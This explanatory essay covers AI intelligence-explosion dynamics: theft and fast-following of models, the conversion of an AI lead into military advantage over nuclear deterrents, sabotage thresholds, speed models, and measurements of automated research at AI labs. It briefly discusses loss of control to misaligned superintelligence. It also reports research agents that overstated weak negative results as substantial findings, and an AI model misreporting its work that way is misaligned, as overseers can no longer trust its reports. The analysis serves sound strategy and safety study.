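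Theft could be very quick. The same paper describes a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and according to the paper, a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to level four or five. Delaney suggests that a follower might still be stealing models deep into an intelligence explosion.

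A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that theft is a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between states. If so, a state that can steal has an alternative to wrecking a data centre, and it doesn't need to announce a bright line before stealing.

How well this works depends on the pace of the recursion and the follower's delay. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, measured at today's pace, and then progresses at a constant multiple of that pace for a year. The table gives the lead at the end of the year, in months of progress at today's pace.

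| Leader's pace | Rival stays at today's pace | Rival follows six months behind | Rival follows one month behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times today's | 12 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 3 times today's | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| 10 times today's | 114 | 60 | 10 |

In the last two columns, the rival reaches each of the leader's results after a fixed delay, so the lead equals the progress the leader makes during that delay. If a lead becomes decisive at 24 months, as in the earlier toy model, a recursion at 1.5 times today's pace produces no decisive lead in any column. At three times today's pace, the lead becomes decisive after nine months, but only if the rival fails to follow. At ten times today's pace, the lead over a rival that stays at today's pace becomes decisive after two months, and following six months behind is too slow to prevent a decisive lead, because the rival would have to follow within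 about ten weeks.

If a recursion speeds up AI progress tenfold, a rival that stays a fixed time behind is also progressing ten times as fast as today. Unless it can steal every new model, it has to run a recursion of its own. Fast-following can therefore preserve the balance of power without preventing recursions, and may even encourage them.

### From an AI lead to military power

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, says the argument for racing depends on superintelligence resembling nuclear weapons, a single development that shifts the balance of power at once. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as industrial technologies did, the leading developer would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

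A state with a brilliant drone design still has to build and test prototypes, equip factories, produce the drones in quantity and train its forces to use them. *Against racing to AGI* cites Ding and Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Progress in robotics has also been comparatively slow, which may limit how quickly AI can speed up manufacturing.

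Expanding the supply of AI chips takes longer than training a new model. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the time to train a new leading model at about three months. They roughly estimate that existing factories would need a year to make as many AI chips as the world already has, and new factories take years to build. They expect these delays to shrink as AI improves, so today's figures may overstate how long these steps would take with very capable AI.

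The hardest part of the conversion is probably disabling a rival's nuclear forces. In a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued that AI can't confer total dominance while nuclear states keep a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Lalwani is a former technology director at the White House National Security Council, and Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

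Delaney explains why even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces. States can physically disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks, which would block the disabling cyberattack that MIRI worries about. He also considers swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions, but expects some launchers to escape. If a state had 600 warheads and an attack disabled 95% of them, 30 would remain. Delaney therefore distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state achieve its aims against any opponent, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. A state that could win a war but might lose several cities still has a strong reason not to start it.

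Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction. He points out that military planners have long considered a first strike on the enemy's nuclear weapons, and that such a strike could start and end a war within hours. *Against racing to AGI* describes one way AI could make this easier, by locating a rival's warheads, missiles and submarines. A state that already has accurate missiles would then need information more than new factories, so manufacturing delays would offer its rival little protection.

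A rival could respond by making its nuclear forces harder to find and destroy. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons probably only give a state time to do this work, and that a state without a comparable AI base would do it too slowly and eventually lose its deterrent.

Delays in building weapons can lengthen the response window even if software improves very quickly. Suppose a recursion produces the design for a decisive weapon in four months, and the leader needs another 14 months to test, build and deploy it. A rival that takes three months to respond would have to start by month 1 if the design alone were decisive, but could wait until month 15 if only the deployed weapon were. A follower six months behind would have the design by month 10, which leaves it eight months to prepare defences before the leader's weapon is deployed.

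This extra time helps only if the rival can still disrupt something. Destroying the data centre after month four would not erase a design that the leader has already copied, so the rival would have to attack weapons factories or test sites, which is closer to ordinary war. The leader might also use its AI to protect its own networks or, as Delaney suggests, to interfere with the rival's AI development before building up its industry and armed forces. A cyberweapon needs no factory, so the rival would lose most of the 14 months if the leader sought that kind of advantage.

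An uncertain prize also gives the leader less reason to race for it. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple table of payoffs in which two states get 3 points each if both hold back, while a state that races alone gets 4. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. The paper then lowers the 4 to 3 to reflect doubts about decisive advantage, so a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. But a state whose rival races still gets 1 point for racing and none for holding back, so restraint depends on each side expecting it from the other.

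### What graded thresholds would look like

Delaney describes even recursive self-improvement as a "quite fuzzy and continuous" red line. Continuous progress makes salami slicing easy, because each step is almost the same as one that rivals have already tolerated. Graded thresholds would attach a limited response to each of several levels. For example, a rival might ask for talks once AI systems did a quarter of a project's research without human review, demand inspections and a cap on the number of AI copies once they did half, and threaten covert sabotage once they did nine tenths or whenever progress exceeded three times the ordinary pace. Crossing a level would have consequences for the project without starting a war, and its leaders would know what to expect at the next one.

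This is close to the escalation ladder and inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja already favour. But even an inspector with full access might find the levels hard to measure. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing how much progress speeds up with 1% more AI labour and with 1% more human labour. They say the handover to AI starts when the AI effect exceeds a tenth of the human effect, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. They call both thresholds arbitrary and think the time between them could range from months to decades.

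If automating AI research takes decades, a rival can work through a graded scale and learn from the response at each level. If it takes months, a project could pass several thresholds during one round of talks, so the scale would give little more warning than a single bright line.

### Why a slow recursion might still need a line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a recursion could outpace rivals without becoming an intelligence explosion. In the threefold row of the table, for example, progress never accelerates after the initial jump, yet a rival that stays at today's pace is two and a half years behind by the end of the year.

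A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, concedes that states would have less incentive to sabotage each other if they were highly confident that the gap would stay small throughout. That confidence would be hard to reach, because a state would have to predict both how fast the recursion would go and how well it could keep up. It might have little evidence about either before the recursion began.

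The disagreement is older than MAIM. The AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarizes the gradualist view and disputes it. On that view, AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread among many projects through trade and theft, and coalitions would form to balance any frontrunner. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A one-year lead would then equal 10 to 100 years at the original pace, a long time to be behind in military technology. But if the faster technology also lets rivals copy each other faster, a one-year lead might be much harder to keep. Kokotajlo came to think that a key argument in his original post was "importantly flawed", and the review offers an improved version.

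A recursion that starts slowly may later speed up. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, progress accelerates only if AI and robots build more chip factories as well as automating software and chip design. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. Power would be more widely spread than in an explosion driven by software alone, since many countries make chips, machinery and energy. China and the Gulf states might do especially well because they can expand industry quickly. Rivals would probably have years of warning, but a slow start wouldn't show that the whole process would be harmless.

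A follower that steals the leader's models could still remain behind if it lacks chips, as Delaney notes about China. The stolen models give it the leader's latest results, but its own chips limit how many copies it can run. Davidson and colleagues argue that in a software-driven explosion, whoever has the most AI chips and the best initial algorithms can move faster and reach advanced capabilities first.

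Suppose the leader progresses at ten times today's pace and the follower steals its newest model every month, which keeps the lead at ten months of ordinary progress. If the leader then tightens its security enough to stop the thefts, and the follower has only enough chips to progress at three times today's pace, the lead grows by seven months every month and reaches 24 months after two months. Even while the thefts continue, the leader can put many more copies of the model to work on weapons or cyberattacks than the follower can. So the follower may be far behind in what it can do with its models, even if they look as good as the leader's.

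Even if the gap stays small, the fear of losing control remains. Delaney points out that China would be no better off under a misaligned American superintelligence, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, than under American domination. Wildeford and Delaney both worry that an AI race could end in catastrophe for everyone. Fast-following makes this danger worse. A follower that runs its own recursion creates a second project that could lose control, and a follower that steals the leader's model also acquires its hidden faults.

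*Against racing to AGI* uses the same fear to argue against decisive advantage, because no state has such an advantage unless someone controls the AI that provides it. It also gives a reason to think a slower recursion would be safer. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next replaces it. The paper borrows a simple model from Carlsmith, in which development is safe only while a developer's AI stays below the level of capability the developer can handle safely. A slow recursion gives safety research more time to keep up, but the project still has to stop if the research falls behind.

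A line meant to prevent loss of control would depend on whether people can check what the AI systems are building, not on the size of the lead. At 1.5 times today's pace, with a rival one month behind, nobody would gain a lead worth going to war over, but the project could still hand its research to systems that its staff no longer understood. Loss of control would hurt the leading state too, so it has its own reason to respect such a line. Threats would matter mainly if its government thought the risk was small or expected its rivals to carry on regardless.

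## How fast models say the software feedback loop would run

Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have published several models of how fast recursive AI improvement would go. Most cover only the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays the same. Their estimates range from weeks to years, and much of that range comes from a few inputs that nobody has measured well.

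### One model, step by step

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, presents a model that is useful to examine in detail because it lists all its inputs and explains where they came from. Eth and Davidson (2025) had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. The later paper tries to estimate how fast progress would become and how far it would go.

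The model begins on the day a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour. It adds no more chips, and it never pauses to let people understand the new systems or check that they are safe. The central equation is:

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

S is software quality, L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments and a is a constant. C stays fixed. L rises in proportion to S because better software lets the same chips do more research, which creates the feedback loop. The exponent α is labour's share in producing research. A λ below 1 means researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, and a β above 0 means improvements get harder to find.

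Two combinations of these exponents matter most. The first, p = λα, measures how much extra researchers help: doubling their number doubles the pace of progress p times. The second is the returns to software research, r = λα/β. Every time the total research effort so far doubles, software doubles r times. If r is 2, software then becomes four times as good, labour quadruples, and the next doubling of effort takes less time than the last. If r is 0.5, labour rises by only about 40%, and the next doubling takes longer. The rule is:

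next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

| Input | Range | Median | Main basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speedup in software progress, compared with 2020 to 2024 | 2 to 32 | 8 | Small surveys and a simple economic model |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Past progress in computer vision, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in tenfold gains in training efficiency | 6 to 16 | 11 | Comparison with human learning, much of it guesswork |
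| Returns to extra researchers (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Two assumed values multiplied together |

With the median inputs, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, so after ten doublings progress is only 1.4 times as fast as on the first day. Most of the speed in the median case therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump, and very little comes from the feedback loop.

The acceleration also ends before software reaches its limits. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at those limits. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, after just under two tenfold gains in the median case, and progress then begins to slow.

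### How much of this is guesswork

The estimate of the initial speedup is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly, their answers implied that software progress would go about ten times faster. When they estimated the separate sources of the speedup, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic model gives 15 times. Forethought chose a median below most of its estimates, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made many of the easy improvements.

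The estimate of r starts from computer vision data from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and then to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines on which to find new ideas, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by 2030.

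The final figure is only 0.2 above 1, and each of these adjustments is larger than that, so a different judgement about any one of them could change the forecast from a loop that speeds up to one that slows down. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that it speeds up at about 60%.

Davidson and Houlden are least sure about the limits of software. A human brain uses roughly 10^24 calculations to learn over a lifetime. If the first automated researcher needs 10^28 to train, it could gain a factor of 10,000 by learning as efficiently as a person. They then add another four to ten orders of magnitude, because a machine could learn from much more data, and better data, than a person sees. Epoch has recorded a hundredfold gain in efficiency over three years for one early language model, but no much larger gain over any period.

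Even the starting rate of progress involves judgement. Epoch estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made to a model after training, and then to three because gains in capability are worth more than extra copies. If six months were the right figure, ten doublings would take twice as long as they would at three.

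### What the model predicts

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. They measured the results in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting progress from both software and chips.

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| Ten years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

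They assume software has recently produced half of all AI progress, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software improvement. They conclude that progress over a year could easily average more than three times its recent pace and might exceed ten times, but would not reach thirty times without a major change in how AI works. They ask readers to trust these estimates to one significant figure at most.

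Before rounding, 57% of the runs reach three years of progress within a year and 41% reach it within four months, so only about 16% take between four months and a year. In the earlier toy model, a recursion that made three years of progress in four months at a constant speed would produce a decisive lead in about ten weeks, before a three-month response could take effect. A recursion that averaged less than three times the ordinary pace would never produce one. With those numbers, in most runs the recursion would either produce a decisive lead before the response could stop it or never produce one at all.

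That reading depends on when the fast months come, because a slow start would give a rival time to prepare.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI gradually speeds up research over five years before fully automating it. The chance of ten years' progress within one year rises from 17% to 32%, apparently because this version begins with higher returns and more distant limits. Rivals might see more signs beforehand, but extremely fast progress would also be more likely to follow. In another version, training runs have to get shorter as progress accelerates, which hardly changes the results.

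### Ten doublings at three speeds

The table uses the doubling rule to illustrate how widely the plausible speeds vary. It assumes a recent doubling time of three months, p = 0.3 and no limit on software. The combinations of speedup and r fall within Forethought's ranges, but Forethought gives no separate probability for any of them.

| Initial speedup | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Timing case |
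| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 3 | 2.9 days | 20 hours | 16.5 days | Too fast to stop |
| 8 | 1.2 | 11 days | 8 days | 3.2 months | Stoppable, with a small margin |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 months | 3.3 months | 23 months | Too slow to matter |

Changing p matters less than changing the other two inputs. Across p's whole range, the fast case takes 11 to 21 days, the middle case 2.8 to 3.5 months and the slow case 18 to 38 months. A limit at the median distance would add only a few days to the middle case.

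Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better by this measure. At the recent pace, software would take 30 months to improve that much, which is equivalent to only 15 months of overall progress. The times in the table therefore don't show when a leader gains a decisive advantage.

We can calculate that date using the earlier toy model, with its six-month head start, 24-month decisive lead and three-month response. We assume that both sides keep adding chips at the same rate, so chips do not change the gap.

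In the fast case, the lead becomes decisive on about day 18, ten weeks before the response arrives. In the middle case, it becomes decisive after 4.1 months, about a month after the response arrives. That margin disappears if the recursion leaves no trace for its first five weeks. In the slow case, the leader is only about eight months ahead when the follower starts its own recursion.

### A faster forecast and a smaller explosion

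AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, forecast a faster takeoff. According to Forethought, the AI 2027 forecasters relied more on estimates of how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance, and less on historical returns to research. They thought an AI that matched the best human programmers would speed up software progress fivefold, and that a superhuman AI researcher would speed it up 417-fold, enough to do a year's worth of software research in 21 hours.

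These figures already allow for limited computing power. Forethought's model gives a roughly 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario, so the two forecasts overlap. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, moved some of its forecast dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding, for example, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. These changes affect when a recursion might begin but are little evidence of how fast it would run.

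According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that the loop could continue for more than one tenfold gain in algorithms, which Forethought equates to about one year of ordinary AI progress. If they are right, a leader that started six months ahead would end up at most 18 months ahead, which is less than the decisive lead in the toy model.

If they are right, the speed of the loop hardly matters to a rival that is close behind, because even a year of progress in one week would not give the leader a decisive lead. The same gain would put the leader two years ahead of a rival that started a year behind, so that rival would be less safe.

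### A calculation that starts at today's pace

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months if returns to research stay at their estimated levels and nothing else gets in the way. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

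Their equation is a version of Forethought's without the term for computing power, so r is λ/β. They average values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's work on three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the last. The pace rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency, and all nine take about 17 months.

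This calculation is cautious in that it includes no sudden jump when AI takes over the research, although Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million top researchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's example assumed the equivalent of one million. If full automation also brought Forethought's eightfold jump, the same equation would shorten the 17 months to about two.

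The value of λ has the opposite effect. At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes the standard model as one in which λ is at most 1. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With that value and the same r of about 1.4, the tenfold rise would take about three years instead of 17 months. So r shows whether progress accelerates, but models with the same r can differ greatly in how soon the acceleration becomes dangerous.

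The value of r is very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress would slow down. The data come from years when computing power grew quickly, and some of the gains credited to software may have depended on larger machines. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research labour from the number of people publishing papers in each field. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, so they may understate r.

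This is not independent confirmation of Forethought's result, because Davidson and Eth co-wrote the paper and several groups working on the question share members and data.

An accelerating recursion also turns a fixed delay into a growing lead. Suppose progress follows this 17-month calculation, and the follower starts an identical recursion six months after the leader. If chips again grow equally on both sides, the leader is about eight months of ordinary progress ahead after a year and 14 months ahead after 17 months. Six weeks later the lead reaches 24 months. If the follower needs three months to respond, it would have to begin when the lead was only 11 months to finish before the lead reached 24, even though it had already started its own recursion.

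### Whether computing power would hold the loop back

All these results would change if AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for computers. Davidson and Houlden assume that more labour can always make up for some of the missing computing power. In their central case, increasing labour a hundredfold with the same chips increases research input tenfold, before allowing for duplicated effort. If every new idea needed its own large experiment, the extra labour could add almost nothing to research input.

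Experiments use a lot of chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have studied whether this would prevent an explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that it would if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would also make larger training runs possible, and the experiments would have to grow with them.

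But small experiments may be enough, since researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. Nobody has good enough data to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt as inconclusive. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 guessed that they would be only 40% slower with a tenth of their computing power. That would make the bottleneck fairly mild, but they were imagining a change they hadn't experienced.

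The bottleneck could also affect training. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, with efficiency rising 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms stop making AI more capable until the company has more chips. The feedback loop might then produce a burst of progress and stall until the company built new data centres, which rivals could see under construction.

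Time can be a bottleneck as well. Ord shows that many models implicitly assume that the time needed for each round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Without that assumption, their curves could not rise towards infinity at a definite date, however large the gain in each round. No one expects infinite capability, though, and even with a fixed time per round, a rival could still be overwhelmed if two or three rounds were enough.

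In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) puts a limit on how quickly the feedback can grow. He compares the research boost from better AI with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the ratio a reproduction number. If the number is 2 and a round of improvement takes three months, about as long as a frontier training run, an early gain can at most double every three months, however much research the project does. Developers might shorten the round by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. If each round took a week, the gain could double every week.

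Burtsev also finds that a loop can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates. Conversely, a large increase in spending can speed up progress without making the loop self-amplifying. Rivals that watched only the pace of new models could therefore misjudge whether the loop had become self-amplifying.

### Whether the loop is already self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do part of the research. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that AI alone can speed up, with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. It requires:

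returns to research × research gained from better AI × better AI gained from better algorithms > 1

Each term measures the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The second term must therefore exceed about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index has to increase research effort by at least 15%.

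The paper reports almost no evidence for this second term but makes a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that using its AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which would make the whole product a little under 0.6. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper, so the real product may be even lower.

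Changing one input reverses the result. Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year across the whole process of developing AI. Using that figure instead of threefold lowers the required increase from 15% a point to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate. In a note published by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

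Their result describes a period when AI still does only part of the research, so it doesn't contradict Forethought's median r of 1.2. They expect the feedback to strengthen as AI does more. A loop that is below the threshold now could pass it later, perhaps before full automation.

An acceleration could also be narrow. If AI can improve some algorithms but not others, the ones it can't improve will eventually limit overall progress. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think an early acceleration would mostly affect work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. That narrowness would reassure a rival worried about cyberweapons less than one worried about factories.

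Forecasters have been fairly cautious about the near term. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which forecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, a measure that combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. These estimates don't show how fast a recursion would run once it began, because they may partly reflect doubt about whether automation will arrive by 2029.

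### When new hardware joins the loop

The models so far mostly hold chips fixed, so the loop runs slower than it would if AI also improved hardware or earned money to buy more of it. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, includes these effects. In its model, research in one field can speed up research in another, and higher economic output can fund more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

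In a simple simulation with complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. As with the other models, the infinity means only that the equations must stop applying at some point.

The six-year curve, like the 17-month one, steepens towards the end. On the simplest curve that reaches infinity after six years, growth is twice its starting rate after three years, four times after four and a half, and ten times after about five years and five months.

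## What has been measured of automated AI research so far

In 2026, AI companies began to publish data on how much of their research is done by AI systems, and METR investigated whether progress at one of them, Anthropic, had sped up. People still direct the research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so these measurements cover only the lead-up to a recursion.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about a fifth of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, but this doesn't show how much sooner the next discovery will come. Anthropic says that estimating this requires evidence from inside the AI companies.

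### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where an AI system finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

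Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. AL3 and AL4 together made up more than 90% of the work, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. None was at AL5, and a recursion in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's sense would need all of the work to be at that level.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. If the ratings are too high by a constant amount, the trend is more reliable than the level. The trend could still be misleading, because a modest improvement in Claude could move a lot of work from just below the AL4 boundary to just above it.

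OpenAI mostly measured how long its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were running. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. If a workday of agent time were worth as much as a researcher's workday, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff alone provide. Under Forethought's median estimate of the returns to extra researchers, that would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. A workday of agent time may be worth much less than a researcher's, though, because agents spend some of it on failed attempts.

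OpenAI also says it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes of tasks and group them by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

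That figure is hard to convert into time saved, because an intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon's work. The classifier also left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine, which may include many of the more open-ended ones. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than its usage figures.

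### What agents do when left alone

Researchers outside the companies have tested whether agents can manage a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions.

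The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own. However, they tested these on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their credit unspent.

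The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later raised and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since built stronger models, so these results may understate what agents can do now.

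Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. For example, they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. AI-written papers have occasionally passed peer review, although a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Conference review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

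### Why a larger share need not mean faster progress

If agents can do the engineering but can't tell whether they have answered the question, a project still has to wait for someone who can. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the effect on the whole project:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the tasks that get faster, and k is how many times faster they become. If 26% of the work became instantaneous and the rest were unchanged, a 100-day project would take 74 days, a speedup of about 1.35. If 90% became instantaneous, it would take 10 days, a speedup of 10.

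This assumes that the tasks run in sequence, that the remaining ones take as long as before, and that Anthropic's 26% is a share of working time. The table adds cases in which AI speeds up work without making it instantaneous, and counts exactly 64% of the work as collaborative.

| Case (speeds invented) | Days left out of 100 | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 26% that AI leads becomes instantaneous | 74 | 1.35 |
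| The 26% that AI leads goes five times as fast | 79 | 1.26 |
| The 64% that people and AI do together goes twice as fast | 68 | 1.47 |
| Both kinds of work speed up, by five times and twice | 47 | 2.1 |
| 90% of all work becomes instantaneous | 10 | 10 |

With these numbers, collaborative work contributes more to the speedup than AI-led work, even though each collaborative task speeds up much less. The widely reported 26% figure includes none of this.

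As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human code review became the bottleneck, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Experiments can also be a bottleneck. If they take 40 of a project's original 100 days and can't go any faster, automating everything else can make the project at most 2.5 times as fast.

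Tasks in real projects can overlap, and then speeding one up may save no time. Finishing the code on Tuesday doesn't help if the chips are busy until Friday. On the other hand, the formula keeps the mix of work the same, and researchers can change it. If writing code takes almost no time, they might write more of it to make each experiment more informative, and so need fewer experiments.

In a personal post, Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how much Anthropic's rise in code output has sped up its research. Some of his colleagues disagree with the post. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time and every result needed a fixed amount of code. Even if coding came to take no time at all, the amount of useful code could at most double. If code output more than doubles, either researchers have found ways to substitute code for other work or some of the extra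 code isn't very useful.

### How much faster progress has become

Measuring the progress itself is more direct. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use.

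Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

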